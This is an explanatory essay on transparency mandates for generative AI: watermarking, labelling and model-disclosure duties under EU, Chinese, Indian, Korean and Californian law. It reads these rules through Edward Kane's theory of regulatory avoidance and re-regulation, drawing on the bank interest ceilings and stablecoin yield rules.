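# Regulation, Avoidance and Re-regulation in Transparency Rules for Generative AI

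## What the transparency rules for generative AI require

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video, much of which passes for something a person wrote, photographed or recorded. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and California have responded with transparency mandates, which are laws that require someone to disclose the use of AI or to publish facts about an AI system. These laws don't ban the output, but people whom disclosure would harm or embarrass have a reason to avoid it. The economist Edward Kane, writing about banks, used the term "regulatory dialectic" for the sequence that tends to follow, in which a rule leads to avoidance and then to a new rule. Whether AI labelling is following the same pattern depends on what the laws require, and of whom.

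Transparency rules for generative AI impose three kinds of duty, and meeting one does not excuse anyone from the others. The company behind an image generator may have to mark its pictures so that software can recognise them. The business that publishes one of those pictures may have to tell its audience that AI made it, much as the company behind a chatbot has to tell users that no human is answering. The developer of the underlying model may have to publish facts about it, such as what data it was trained on or how the company guards against dangerous uses.

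### Who must act, and to what end

The EU has the most detailed rules on marks and labels. They are in Article 50 of its AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. The duties differ for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. Either can be based outside Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a foreign company that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU counts as a deployer. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will work from them.

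The Commission hopes that disclosure will reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and that people who know where content came from will make better decisions about it. With chatbots, the worry is more that people will rely on them too much. Someone who knows that the adviser is a machine can decide how far to trust it. Marks on AI-generated content also help fact-checkers, researchers and the large platforms that EU law already requires to assess how fakes might affect elections.

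Because people know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe this "liar's dividend" in *Mapping AI Policy* and list it among the reasons why misinformation is hard to regulate. Marking AI content can expose fakes but helps only a little with this problem, because a missing mark does not prove that a recording is real.

### How marks, labels and detectors work

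A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to AI output that software can detect. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear. *AI made it?*, a client note from the consulting firm Ecovis, contrasts the mark, which it calls "invisible plumbing", with a caption, banner or spoken statement.

One common mark is provenance metadata, signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. The generator writes a short statement that the image is AI-made, computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs the two together with a key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the provider wrote the statement and that nobody has changed the file since. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for such metadata without naming a technology. IPTC (2026), the standards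 body of the news media, thinks that only C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, fits the description.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself, usually imperceptible to people. In an image, the generator shifts many pixel values by tiny amounts, and a detector checks for that pattern. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest before each new word, then nudges the model towards the favoured part. A detector with the key repeats the sorting and counts how many words fall in the favoured part.

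If the favoured part is a fraction γ of the vocabulary, then unmarked text of T words should contain about γT favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). When γ is one half, 200 words of unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that, and unmarked text would contain that many or more less than once in a hundred million tries. The same proportion in a 20-word passage is 14 favoured words, and unmarked text would contain at least that many about one time in seventeen. Short text contains too few words to show a convincing pattern, which helps to explain why the Code exempts very short text and asks for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

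A detector of this kind looks for one particular mark. Finding the mark is strong evidence that the content came from that provider's system. If the detector finds nothing, the content may be human work, the output of another company's system, or marked content that has lost its mark. Software can also look for traces that AI generation leaves without any mark, known as forensic detection, but the experts who drafted the Code judged this method too immature to satisfy the law and left it optional. For now, IPTC points out, a fact-checker has to upload a suspicious image to each company's tool in turn. Companies that have signed the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

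### The duty to mark output for machines

In the EU, providers of AI systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text must both mark the output and offer a way to detect the mark. Together, the marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The European Commission takes "robust" to mean that the detector still works after ordinary changes such as compression, and after deliberate attacks. It takes "interoperable" to mean that one company's marks and detectors work with everyone else's. All four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost and the state of the art into account.

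Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing, which the Commission says includes grammar correction, translation, minor cropping and red-eye removal. They must mark summaries, face swaps and composite images. Source code is exempt, as are single words and captions, messages sent only between machines, some purely technical output inside companies, and systems authorised by law for criminal investigation. Open-source AI systems are not exempt, but the maker of a model has no marking duty under Article 50 until someone builds the model into a system.

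The Code translates the four adjectives into technical measures. Signatories mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Signatories must also offer a free detector, open to the general public wherever the public may encounter the content, although they may restrict the less reliable detectors for plain text to verified experts. Signing is optional, but the duties under Article 50 apply either way. A company that does not sign has to show the authorities by other means that it complies, and will probably have to answer more of their questions. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

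California's AI Transparency Act resembles the European marking duty but covers less. Curl and Rozenshtein summarise it as requiring developers to enable watermarking and provenance features. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

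### The duty to tell people

European law splits this duty between providers and deployers. The provider of a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent that deals with people must design the system so that they know, from the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms of service or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. Providers are exempt where the AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience have "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant that only professional developers can reach meets this test, but a customer-service chatbot on a shopping site does not.

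Deployers must label deepfakes, which the AI Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic image of an invented person can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

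Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check does not count as review. The labelling duty applies only to professional use, and the Commission says it does not cover deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), companies that sign the deployers' section of the Code promise to place an icon or label where people will notice it at once under normal conditions.

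A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower.

China divides labelling duties among the companies that generate content, platforms and users. Under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, the generating company must add a visible label when the output could mislead the public, and must write a hidden record into the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that record, and users who post AI content must declare it. Users may ask the generating company for a copy without the visible label, but they then take over the duty to label it. The measures set no fines, so regulators punish breaches under other laws.

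India also relies on platforms. Under February 2026 amendments to its information technology rules, services that offer tools for making realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent provenance data. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. Routine good-faith editing and plain text are exempt. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, which is probably worse for a large platform than a fine.

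South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that offer AI products and services, not to the people and firms that only use them. These companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI. They must also identify its output as AI-made, with a clear notice when the output is hard to tell from reality. Failing to give the advance notice can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

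### The duty to publish facts about a model

The remaining duty concerns the model itself, whereas marks and labels concern a particular picture or conversation. It applies to the developer whether or not anyone uses the model to deceive. In the EU it falls on providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office, and adopt a copyright policy. They must also write technical documentation, which goes to the companies that build on the model and to regulators on request, but not to the public. Developers of open-source models can skip the documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that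 the maximum fine is the same as for Article 50.

California has two laws of this kind, both in force since January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems and has no penalty clause of its own. The other, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, concerns safety and requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when they release such a model. Any of these developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish the framework they use to assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from them.

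| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Main exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | Provider | System generates or alters images, audio, video or text | Standard editing, source code, some industrial output | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, AI interaction notice | Provider | System deals directly with people | Cases where the AI is obvious | Same |
| EU, labels | Deployer | Deepfake, or text on matters of public interest | Personal use; text under human review and editorial responsibility | Same |
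| EU, model facts | Provider of a general-purpose model | Model goes on the EU market | Lighter duties for open-source models | Same |
| China, labelling measures | Generating company, platform, user | AI-made content | Visible label only: user may request a copy without it | Set by other laws |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider with over 1 million monthly users | AI-made images, video or audio | Text; smaller providers | $5,000 per violation per day |
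| California, training data | Developer | Release of a generative system | Some security, aviation and defence systems | None in the act itself |
| California, frontier models | Developer | Model trained with over 10^26 operations | Fewer duties below $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| India, IT rules | Toolmaker, large platform | Realistic synthetic images, audio or video | Text; routine editing | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
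| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Company offering the AI product | Generative product or output | Those who merely use AI | 30 million won |

### One image, from prompt to feed

Suppose the marketing manager of a hotel in Porto uploads a snapshot of the hotel's terrace to an image generator and asks for something more inviting. The generator returns a photorealistic image that shows the terrace at sunset, twice its real size and full of guests who do not exist.

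First, the company that provides the generator must mark the file and make a detector available, wherever it has its headquarters. If it has signed the Code, it adds signed metadata and a watermark to the picture. If the manager made her request through a chat window, the company must also have told her that she was dealing with AI, unless that was obvious.

The manager now wants to post the picture as an advertisement. The duty passes to the hotel, which is the deployer because employees who act on its instructions do not count as separate deployers. The picture is almost certainly a deepfake, since one of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated product image in an advertisement that misleads people about how the product looks. The hotel therefore needs a visible label. The hidden mark is not enough, because guests scrolling past cannot see it. If the manager had changed only the sky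 and left the terrace as it is, the hotel could probably have done without the label, because the Commission allows an AI-generated background behind a real car as long as the advertisement does not mislead anyone about the car. If the hotel had commissioned the advertisement from an agency and had no say over the use of AI, the agency would be the deployer.

The AI Act's transparency rules do not bind a social media platform that only distributes the picture, because it is neither provider nor deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on fakes as one way to do so. In China, the platform would have to look for the hidden record in the file and add a visible label if it found one. If it found no record but the hotel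 declared the picture AI-made, the label would say that the picture may be AI-made. If it found only other traces of generation, the label would say that the picture is suspected to be AI-made. In India, a large platform would have to ask the hotel whether the picture was AI-made and then check the answer. From 2027, California will require large platforms to show users any provenance data they find.

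The law requires disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission treats this as the moment when the person wants to check the content and opens the provider's detector. A viewer who doubts a picture can therefore check it, but people who never think to check learn nothing from the mark.

Suppose, finally, that a former guest had made the same picture at home and posted it for fun. The provider would have the same duty, and the file would carry the same marks. But the guest is not a deployer, so nobody in the EU would have to label the picture. The same feed could then show the hotel's version with a label and the guest's without one.

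## The regulatory dialectic and the case of deposit interest ceilings

EU lawmakers chose not to regulate private posting, so the former guest who posts the hotel picture without a label is not avoiding the rules. Avoidance begins when people arrange their affairs to fall on the unregulated side of such a line. Edward Kane, an economist at Ohio State University and later at Boston College, spent nearly forty years studying how that happens in banking and how governments respond. He set out the theory in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, a lecture given in April 1976 and published in 1977. Members of Congress were then proposing to steer credit towards housing, small businesses and other favoured borrowers. Kane thought that lenders and borrowers would defeat such schemes, often without breaking any law, and he wanted to explain why governments would keep trying.

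The word "dialectic" comes from Hegel's philosophy, in which a thesis meets its antithesis and the conflict ends in a synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next conflict. In Kane's version, the thesis is a rule, the antithesis is whatever people do to avoid it, and the synthesis is a revised rule that starts the next round.

### Why governments write controls and then add to them

In Kane's account, regulation begins when people who lose out in a market, such as home buyers who cannot get a mortgage when money is tight, ask the government to regulate whoever they hold responsible. Politicians oblige because it wins votes, and they can win votes again years later by repealing the rule. Cost does little to restrain them because a restriction on lending, unlike a subsidy, hardly appears in the government's budget. But banks, customers and officials spend time complying with the rule, enforcing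 it and looking for ways around it.

When a rule is new, few people know how to avoid it. With time and practice, people find more and better ways, and word spreads. Kane therefore expected a control's unintended effects to grow, relative to the intended ones, the longer it stayed in force.

A control has to be popular to pass in a democracy, so for a long while its supporters blame its early failures on weak enforcement or a drafting error. Legislators also tend to see the rule's success as a test of their authority. They respond with tougher penalties and more reporting, which is why Kane wrote that a set of controls "typically feeds on its initial failures". The set usually keeps growing until ordinary citizens can see that it costs a lot and achieves little. By then the supporting coalition has weakened and opponents may be able to force a repeal, although a rule can outlive its purpose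 if its remaining supporters are well placed.

An industry that expects a rule can try to pre-empt it by regulating itself. Kane accepted that some of these efforts are sincere and effective, but he thought many were placebos, meant to calm the public while leaving the industry free to relax its promises later. His example dates from September 1974, when the Federal Advisory Council, a group of leading bankers that advises the Federal Reserve, published a statement on which kinds of loan banks ought to favour. The Fed then surveyed banks twice, using leading questions. Most banks replied that they did not approve loans for speculative purposes, and none reported that such loans had become a significantly larger share of its lending. In 1975 the Fed and the bankers lobbied hard against a bill that would have written the council's criteria into law. In February 1976 the Fed's chairman, Arthur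 Burns, told a House committee that the guidelines against speculative lending were "dormant".

### Avoidance and evasion

Avoidance means keeping to a rule's words while escaping its purpose. Evasion means breaking the rule and hoping not to be noticed, and circumvention covers both. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, illustrated the difference with children. Some defy their parents, while others obey and still get what they want, like the child who is in bed at nine as told but reads a comic by torchlight.

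Parents can punish the comic reader as if he had disobeyed. A government that answers to appeal courts mostly cannot punish an avoider, because he has done nothing that the rule forbids. It must first change the rule, or at least its interpretation of the rule, a step Kane called re-regulation. Evasion leads officials to police the same rule more, whereas avoidance forces them to write a new one, so avoidance continues the cycle of avoidance and re-regulation.

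Kane's two main historical cases fall on either side of this line. Under Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, some people could still buy liquor on a doctor's prescription, but demand moved mainly to bootleggers, who were breaking the law. When the government capped the interest that banks could pay, savers and banks found legal ways around the caps. Kane compared both cases to squeezing a balloon, which moves the gas to wherever the hands are not. Displacement is this movement of an activity to a product, firm, place or tool that the rule does not cover, and it can be lawful or unlawful.

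By 2013 Kane divided the gaps that avoiders use into statutory gaps, where no law covers the product, and procedural gaps, where the firm has designed the product to fall outside supervisors' existing routines. He also included firms that had not yet used either kind of gap but could redesign their products to do so as soon as the gain exceeded the cost.

A gap becomes harder to close once many people depend on it. Federal insurance covers an American bank deposit only up to a limit. The company Promontory built a network that splits a large deposit into pieces below the limit and swaps them among member banks, letting one depositor insure as much as $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by the time Kane wrote. He concluded that high volume "establishes the equivalent of a squatters right", because authorities hesitate to take away something in wide use. Regulators can close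 a workaround most easily when it is new and small, but that is also when they know least about what it does.

Regulatory arbitrage, one way of avoiding a rule, means choosing whichever of several sets of rules costs least. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, counted the choices open to American deposit institutions. A commercial bank or a savings-and-loan association could take its charter from any of the fifty states or from the federal government, and a savings bank could choose among seventeen states and the federal government. An institution willing to be based anywhere therefore had as many as 120 regulatory settings to choose from. The regulatory dialectic includes avoidance, the official response and what firms do next.

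Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities try to use it as a means of control. Plenty of avoidance involves no measure. For example, a bank that gives a saver a toaster because it may not pay her interest doesn't distort any statistic. But the law does apply to avoidance when a rule sets a numerical requirement. International bank rules require capital in proportion to a bank's risk-weighted assets, and Kane described how banks made this ratio look better by manipulating their reserves for bad loans and selling their least risky assets. He cited research which found that the ratio did not help predict which banks would need rescuing in the 2008 crisis.

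### Why firms move faster than agencies

Kane reduced the game to three types of move: officials adjust a rule; firms quickly and inventively lobby, spread disinformation and avoid the rule; and officials re-regulate, usually slowly. Most of the theory's force comes from this difference in speed. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he had already hypothesized that managers of banks and savings institutions adapt more efficiently, on average, than managers of the agencies that supervise them. When technology and markets change faster and less predictably, firms respond sooner and agencies respond later, which widens the gap.

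Kane gave several reasons for the difference. In the lecture he attributed it largely to staffing, because private firms have more and better staff and civil servants have almost no personal stake in the outcome. In 1984 he added that politically appointed agency heads have short horizons and cannot act on an agency's economic interests alone. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm*, pointed out that slow managers in a private firm risk a takeover. An agency has no share price, and it comes closest to a takeover in a crisis or around an election.

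The 1984 paper also has a simple model of when a rule stops working. Suppose that the law forbids one firm to sell two products, such as bank deposits and insurance, that would be cheaper to produce together. Let C(X₁, X₂) be the cost of producing both in one firm, C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) the cost of producing them in separate firms, and A the cost of the cheapest known way round the ban, for instance through a subsidiary. Firms will get round the ban when

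C(X₁, X₂) + A < C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂)

or, put another way, when the saving from joint production is greater than A.

Kane's figures show how technology can make a rule ineffective. At first joint production costs 8, separate production costs 10 and avoidance costs 3. Avoiding the rule would save 2 in production costs for an outlay of 3, so the rule holds. Better computers then cut the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. Avoidance now saves 3 for an outlay of 2, so the rule fails although nobody has relaxed it. Society is no better off, because if enforcement costs 3 throughout, the total waste is 5 both before the change (3 for enforcement and 2 in forgone savings) and after it (3 for enforcement and 2 for avoidance).

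A rule with loopholes can still satisfy this condition if exploiting them costs more than it is worth, and continues to do so as technology gets cheaper.

### Deposit rates, round by round

The case Kane knew best began in the 1930s, when the US government barred banks from paying interest on demand deposits, the money in ordinary checking accounts. The government wanted to stop banks from endangering themselves by competing too hard for this money. Banks kept competing by offering interest in kind, which only large customers received. They serviced these customers' accounts for much less than it cost them, lent to them at favourable rates, and promised them loans however tight money became. Kane thought that regulators could not outlaw these benefits without an enormous enforcement effort and serious damage to the freedom of banks and their customers.

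In the early 1970s computers made it possible to pay large customers openly. Whenever the balance in a company's checking account rose above an agreed minimum, the bank automatically sold the company securities and promised to buy them back on a set date at a set price, with interest for the time between. This was legally a repurchase agreement, but in substance the bank was paying interest on a checking account. Savings banks in New England offered households something similar in the form of savings accounts from which they could pay other people by written order, much like a cheque. The industry called these NOW accounts, for "negotiable order of withdrawal".

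From 1966 the government set separate ceilings on the interest that banks and thrifts could pay on savings deposits. It wanted to protect the profit margins of the thrifts, the specialised savings institutions that financed most mortgages, and to keep mortgages cheap. In every boom, however, market interest rates rose well above the ceilings, and savers could see that they would earn more elsewhere.

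Banks first offered gifts, such as electrical appliances and cutlery, and regulators had to restrict these almost from the beginning. Richer savers had better options, such as short-term government securities, so the government raised the minimum purchase for these. It also barred households and non-financial companies from lending in the overnight market that banks use among themselves. In 1974 some firms proposed to issue notes that would pay interest linked to market rates and that holders could cash in every six months. After members of Congress threatened legislation, the firms agreed not to let holders cash in the notes for the first two years. Each of these responses extended the ceilings to something that had little to do with savings accounts.

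The government removed the ceilings on certificates of deposit (fixed-term deposits) of $100,000 or more, for short terms in 1970 and for longer ones in 1973. This made possible the most important workaround, the money-market fund, which pools small sums from many savers and invests them in large certificates and other high-rate instruments that none of them could afford alone. Kane reported that these funds held $3.7 billion by December 1975 and that more and more of them let customers withdraw on demand. He expected them to double or triple in size as word spread and market rates rose. In March 1976 bank regulators proposed to stop banks from paying above-ceiling rates on pooled money. Kane thought this would hurt the banks far more than the funds' customers, who could go elsewhere.

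His forecast was much too low. Market rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, and by the end of 1982 the funds held more than $200 billion. Congress passed a law in 1980 that phased out the ceilings on savings over six years and allowed NOW accounts nationwide. A second law in 1982 let banks and thrifts offer an account designed to compete with the funds. The last ceilings on savings ended in 1986, but the ban on paying interest on business checking accounts lasted until 2011. Savers with $100,000 had begun to escape the ceilings in 1970, sixteen years before some of those with the least money. Kane had complained in 1976 that the ceilings left the smallest savers unable to earn a return that kept up with inflation.

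The ceilings also did little for the people they were supposed to help. Kane cited econometric studies finding that subsidising thrifts' mortgage lending at the expense of small savers had virtually no long-run effect on the stock of housing. When rates were high, money left the thrifts and some mortgage lending moved to weaker lenders, such as real estate investment trusts. Kane also noted that repeal would be harder because the funds owed their market to the ceilings and so had a reason to lobby for keeping them. Firms that profit from a successful workaround can in this way become defenders of the rule they avoid.

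The ceilings still had an effect, though. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl (2021) argue in *The Financial Origins of the Rise and Fall of American Inflation* that the ceilings discouraged saving so strongly that they helped to cause the high inflation of the period, and that their repeal sent deposit rates sharply higher. The inflation argument is ambitious, and other explanations exist. But the jump in deposit rates alone suggests that the ceilings still constrained many savers, because rates would have had little reason to jump if most savers had already found a way around them. A rule that is widely avoided can still bind people who don't know how to avoid it or can't afford to.

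### Interest on stablecoins

Kane picked his own examples, so a case that began decades later is a fairer test. In 2025 Congress passed another ban on interest, this time for stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise a steady value, usually one dollar. President Trump signed the law, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Federal Reserve proposes new stablecoin rules* (2026). Banks had a familiar fear that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) explains that Congress responded by barring issuers such as Circle and Tether from paying interest or rewards.

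According to *GENIUS Act*, a summary by the law firm Dechert, the ban covers any payment of interest or yield, in cash or tokens, that an issuer makes directly to a holder solely for holding, using or retaining the coin. It does not mention the crypto exchanges where customers buy and keep their coins. An exchange could therefore reward customers for their stablecoin balances, under a commercial agreement with the issuer that made this worthwhile. The customer would get something very like interest without any payment from the issuer to the holder.

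The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will supervise many issuers, tried to close this gap in its proposed *GENIUS Act Regulations* of February 2026. If an issuer had an agreement to pay an affiliate or a related company, and that company had an agreement to pay holders, the OCC would presume that the issuer was paying interest unless the issuer proved otherwise. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Proposes GENIUS Act Implementing Rules* that the agency thought it impossible to identify all, or even most, of the third-party arrangements that issuers might use to evade the ban. The OCC expected to be slower than the firms it regulates, as Kane's account would predict, so it shifted the burden of proof to issuers instead of trying to list the workarounds.

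After the Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, objected that the presumption went beyond what Congress had intended, the OCC dropped it from the final rule, issued on 21 October 2026. Accounts differ on how far the OCC retreated. Roll Call interprets the rule as barring exchanges from paying customers merely for holding or using stablecoins, with the OCC judging rewards for other activities case by case. Those activities are likely to include lending coins to a pool that other people trade against. EconoTimes' *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism* (2026) describes a rule without the proposed limits on platform rewards, and the head of the American Bankers Association complained that it would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms". The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin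 Framework* (2026). In September, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) asked for comments on its own proposals for the issuers it supervises.

Congress has not settled the question either. The Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill that the House had passed, would have given regulators a year to decide which rewards to allow, excluding any "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit. It would also have let them ban payments they had previously allowed if rewards drained enough deposits from community banks. Republican senators released a revised text the day before the vote, but Williams (2026), in *New crypto bill looks at stablecoin yield, but passage still unlikely*, saw little reason for Democrats to support it. PYMNTS (2026) reports in *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* that the bill failed to get the votes it needed to proceed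 on 15 September. Democrats then won control of Congress in November. In *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Crypto, Banks and Stablecoin Regulation*, PYMNTS (2026) expects this to threaten the industry's legislative plans and change who interprets the existing law. As of early December 2026, the bill is stalled and the softened rule on exchange rewards is not yet in force.

The first half of the case follows Kane's sequence closely. A ban on interest led a firm that the ban did not name to offer a substitute, and an agency then tried to bring the substitute under the ban. The substitute appeared much faster than money-market funds did, because the gap was in the statute from the start and nobody had to search for it. This fits Kane's 2013 remark that rules and loopholes are written into a text at the same time.

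The second half fits less well. Based on the lecture, one would expect early failure to produce a tougher rule, but the OCC weakened its proposal within eight months. Kane's theory allows for this because lobbying is one of his three types of move, but he did not say when lobbying should succeed.

Bankers and crypto advocates also disagree about whether the exchanges are avoiding anything. The bankers say that Congress meant to protect local lending and that exchange rewards defeat that purpose. The crypto advocates argue that tighter restrictions would protect established banks from a competitor. If Congress meant only to stop issuers from paying, the exchanges are doing something it chose to permit. Calling this avoidance assumes that the law has a purpose to defeat, but a law passed as a compromise may have no single purpose.

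### Objections to the theory

Regulation is only one reason firms innovate. Herbert Baer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, made this point about banks in 1988, and it counts against the claim that deposit ceilings alone produced the money-market fund. Cheap computing also mattered, since a fund has to keep track of a great many small accounts. Even Kane wrote in 1991 that "technological change, not regulatory change" had been the primary force in transforming financial markets.

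He needed a weaker claim, that rules affect which inventions are profitable. The later history of the funds gives this claim some support. If the ceilings had been the only reason for the funds to exist, the funds should have disappeared once banks could offer a competing account in December 1982. Instead, they lost nearly a fifth of their assets in the following year and had more than recovered by the end of 1984. The ceilings therefore seem to explain part of the boom, although market interest rates had also fallen, which makes the effect of the ceilings hard to isolate. The objection still points to a useful distinction between avoidance and drift, in which a rule loses its reach because technology has changed, without anyone trying to escape it. Seeing a rule fail is not enough to tell which has happened.

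Russell Funk and Daniel Hirschman extended the argument in a 2014 article on the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. They traced the history of swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Swaps did not fit the regulators' categories of loan, security and future, and they escaped close scrutiny for decades. Both kinds of bank sold them, which put the two in direct competition and eroded the separation the law was meant to maintain. In their account, innovation preceded deregulation, whereas Kane treats innovation as a response to an existing rule.

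Kane could reply that his 1991 paper allows for this order. He argued there that financial deregulation happened in two stages. New competitors first entered protected markets with substitute products, and officials later ratified what they could no longer prevent. He also treated deregulation as a special case of re-regulation, in which officials loosen at least one restraint and tighten none. This accounts for the sequence of events, but it does not answer Funk and Hirschman's point about categories, that an ambiguous product can get past a regulator even if its inventors did not intend it to.

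The same product can then be used to avoid regulation. An American insurer that guarantees a bond must set aside reserves and sell the guarantee only to someone who would lose money if the bond defaulted. AIG sold the same protection as swaps, through subsidiaries that did business in convenient foreign jurisdictions, and neither requirement applied. Kane counted this as regulatory arbitrage. The swaps contributed to losses that led to a government rescue of roughly $180 billion in 2008.

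A harder problem is that the theory fits almost any outcome. If officials tighten or loosen a rule after firms avoid it, that counts as re-regulation, and if they do nothing, they are being slow, as Kane expected. He wrote in the lecture that the conflict "can resolve itself in numerous ways", and in 2013 that the game has no stationary equilibrium. The theory therefore cannot forecast how a given rule will end, or when.

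Parts of Kane's account could still turn out to be false. He expected the unintended effects of a control to grow relative to the intended ones as the control ages, so a rule that people circumvent less each year would count against him. So would an agency that regularly closed gaps faster than firms opened them, or a rule that collapsed while avoiding it still cost more than it was worth. He expected officials to keep up, and a rule to hold, only where the community strongly disapproves of the conduct. Without that support, he wrote, regulating a flow of forbidden goods is like trying to make hungry fish swim away from food.

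His evidence is a weak test of these claims, because he drew it from controls that had failed. Prohibition and the deposit ceilings are well known largely because they went wrong. In the lecture he listed many other American credit controls, from limits on borrowing against shares to the minimum down payments of the 1940s, but he did not work out how many of them borrowers had got around. His cases are good evidence that the cycle happens and of how it runs, but not of how often legislators should expect it.

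## Exemptions, definitions and size thresholds

A company can avoid a transparency mandate by designing its product so that the mandate never applies, without stripping out a watermark or hiding a label. Similarly, crypto exchanges could reward their customers because Congress had banned only stablecoin issuers from paying interest.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for avoidance strategies in the EU's AI Act. They included a strategy only if it follows the letter of the law, goes against its intent and saves the firm money. They cite estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 for some systems. They sort the strategies into three tiers (scope, exemptions and categories) according to how much of the Act still applies if the strategy works.

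A firm outside the Act's scope avoids all of its requirements. The Act regulates "AI systems" but not software that only follows rules written by people, so a firm can put people or ordinary software between the AI and the public. For example, a shop could have a language model write ten thousand answers to customers' questions, then use a simple keyword search to choose among them. Customers would deal only with the search program, and the shop could argue that it need not mention AI. A shop could also have an employee press "send" on each reply the model drafts. The European Commission has partly ruled out this second method. Under its guidelines, the mere possibility of human review should not be used to avoid the duty to disclose AI, and the notice is waived only where staff have properly reviewed the replies and send them as the customer's main contact. The prepared answers are more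 likely to avoid the duty, because the guidelines exclude rule-based automatic replies and tools that only retrieve existing content.

Exemptions help firms whose products the AI Act would otherwise cover. Yew and colleagues give the example of Japan, which used to kill about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The AI Act exempts systems that a firm develops and uses solely for research. One of the Commission's examples is an experiment on whether people can tell a talking machine from a person, in which the researchers need not tell participants when they are talking to a machine. A company could describe the first months of an undisclosed telephone sales bot as a similar experiment. According to the Commission, the exemption ends when the system also serves another purpose, and the separate exemption for testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world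 conditions. It would still be debatable how much of a commercial pilot is research.

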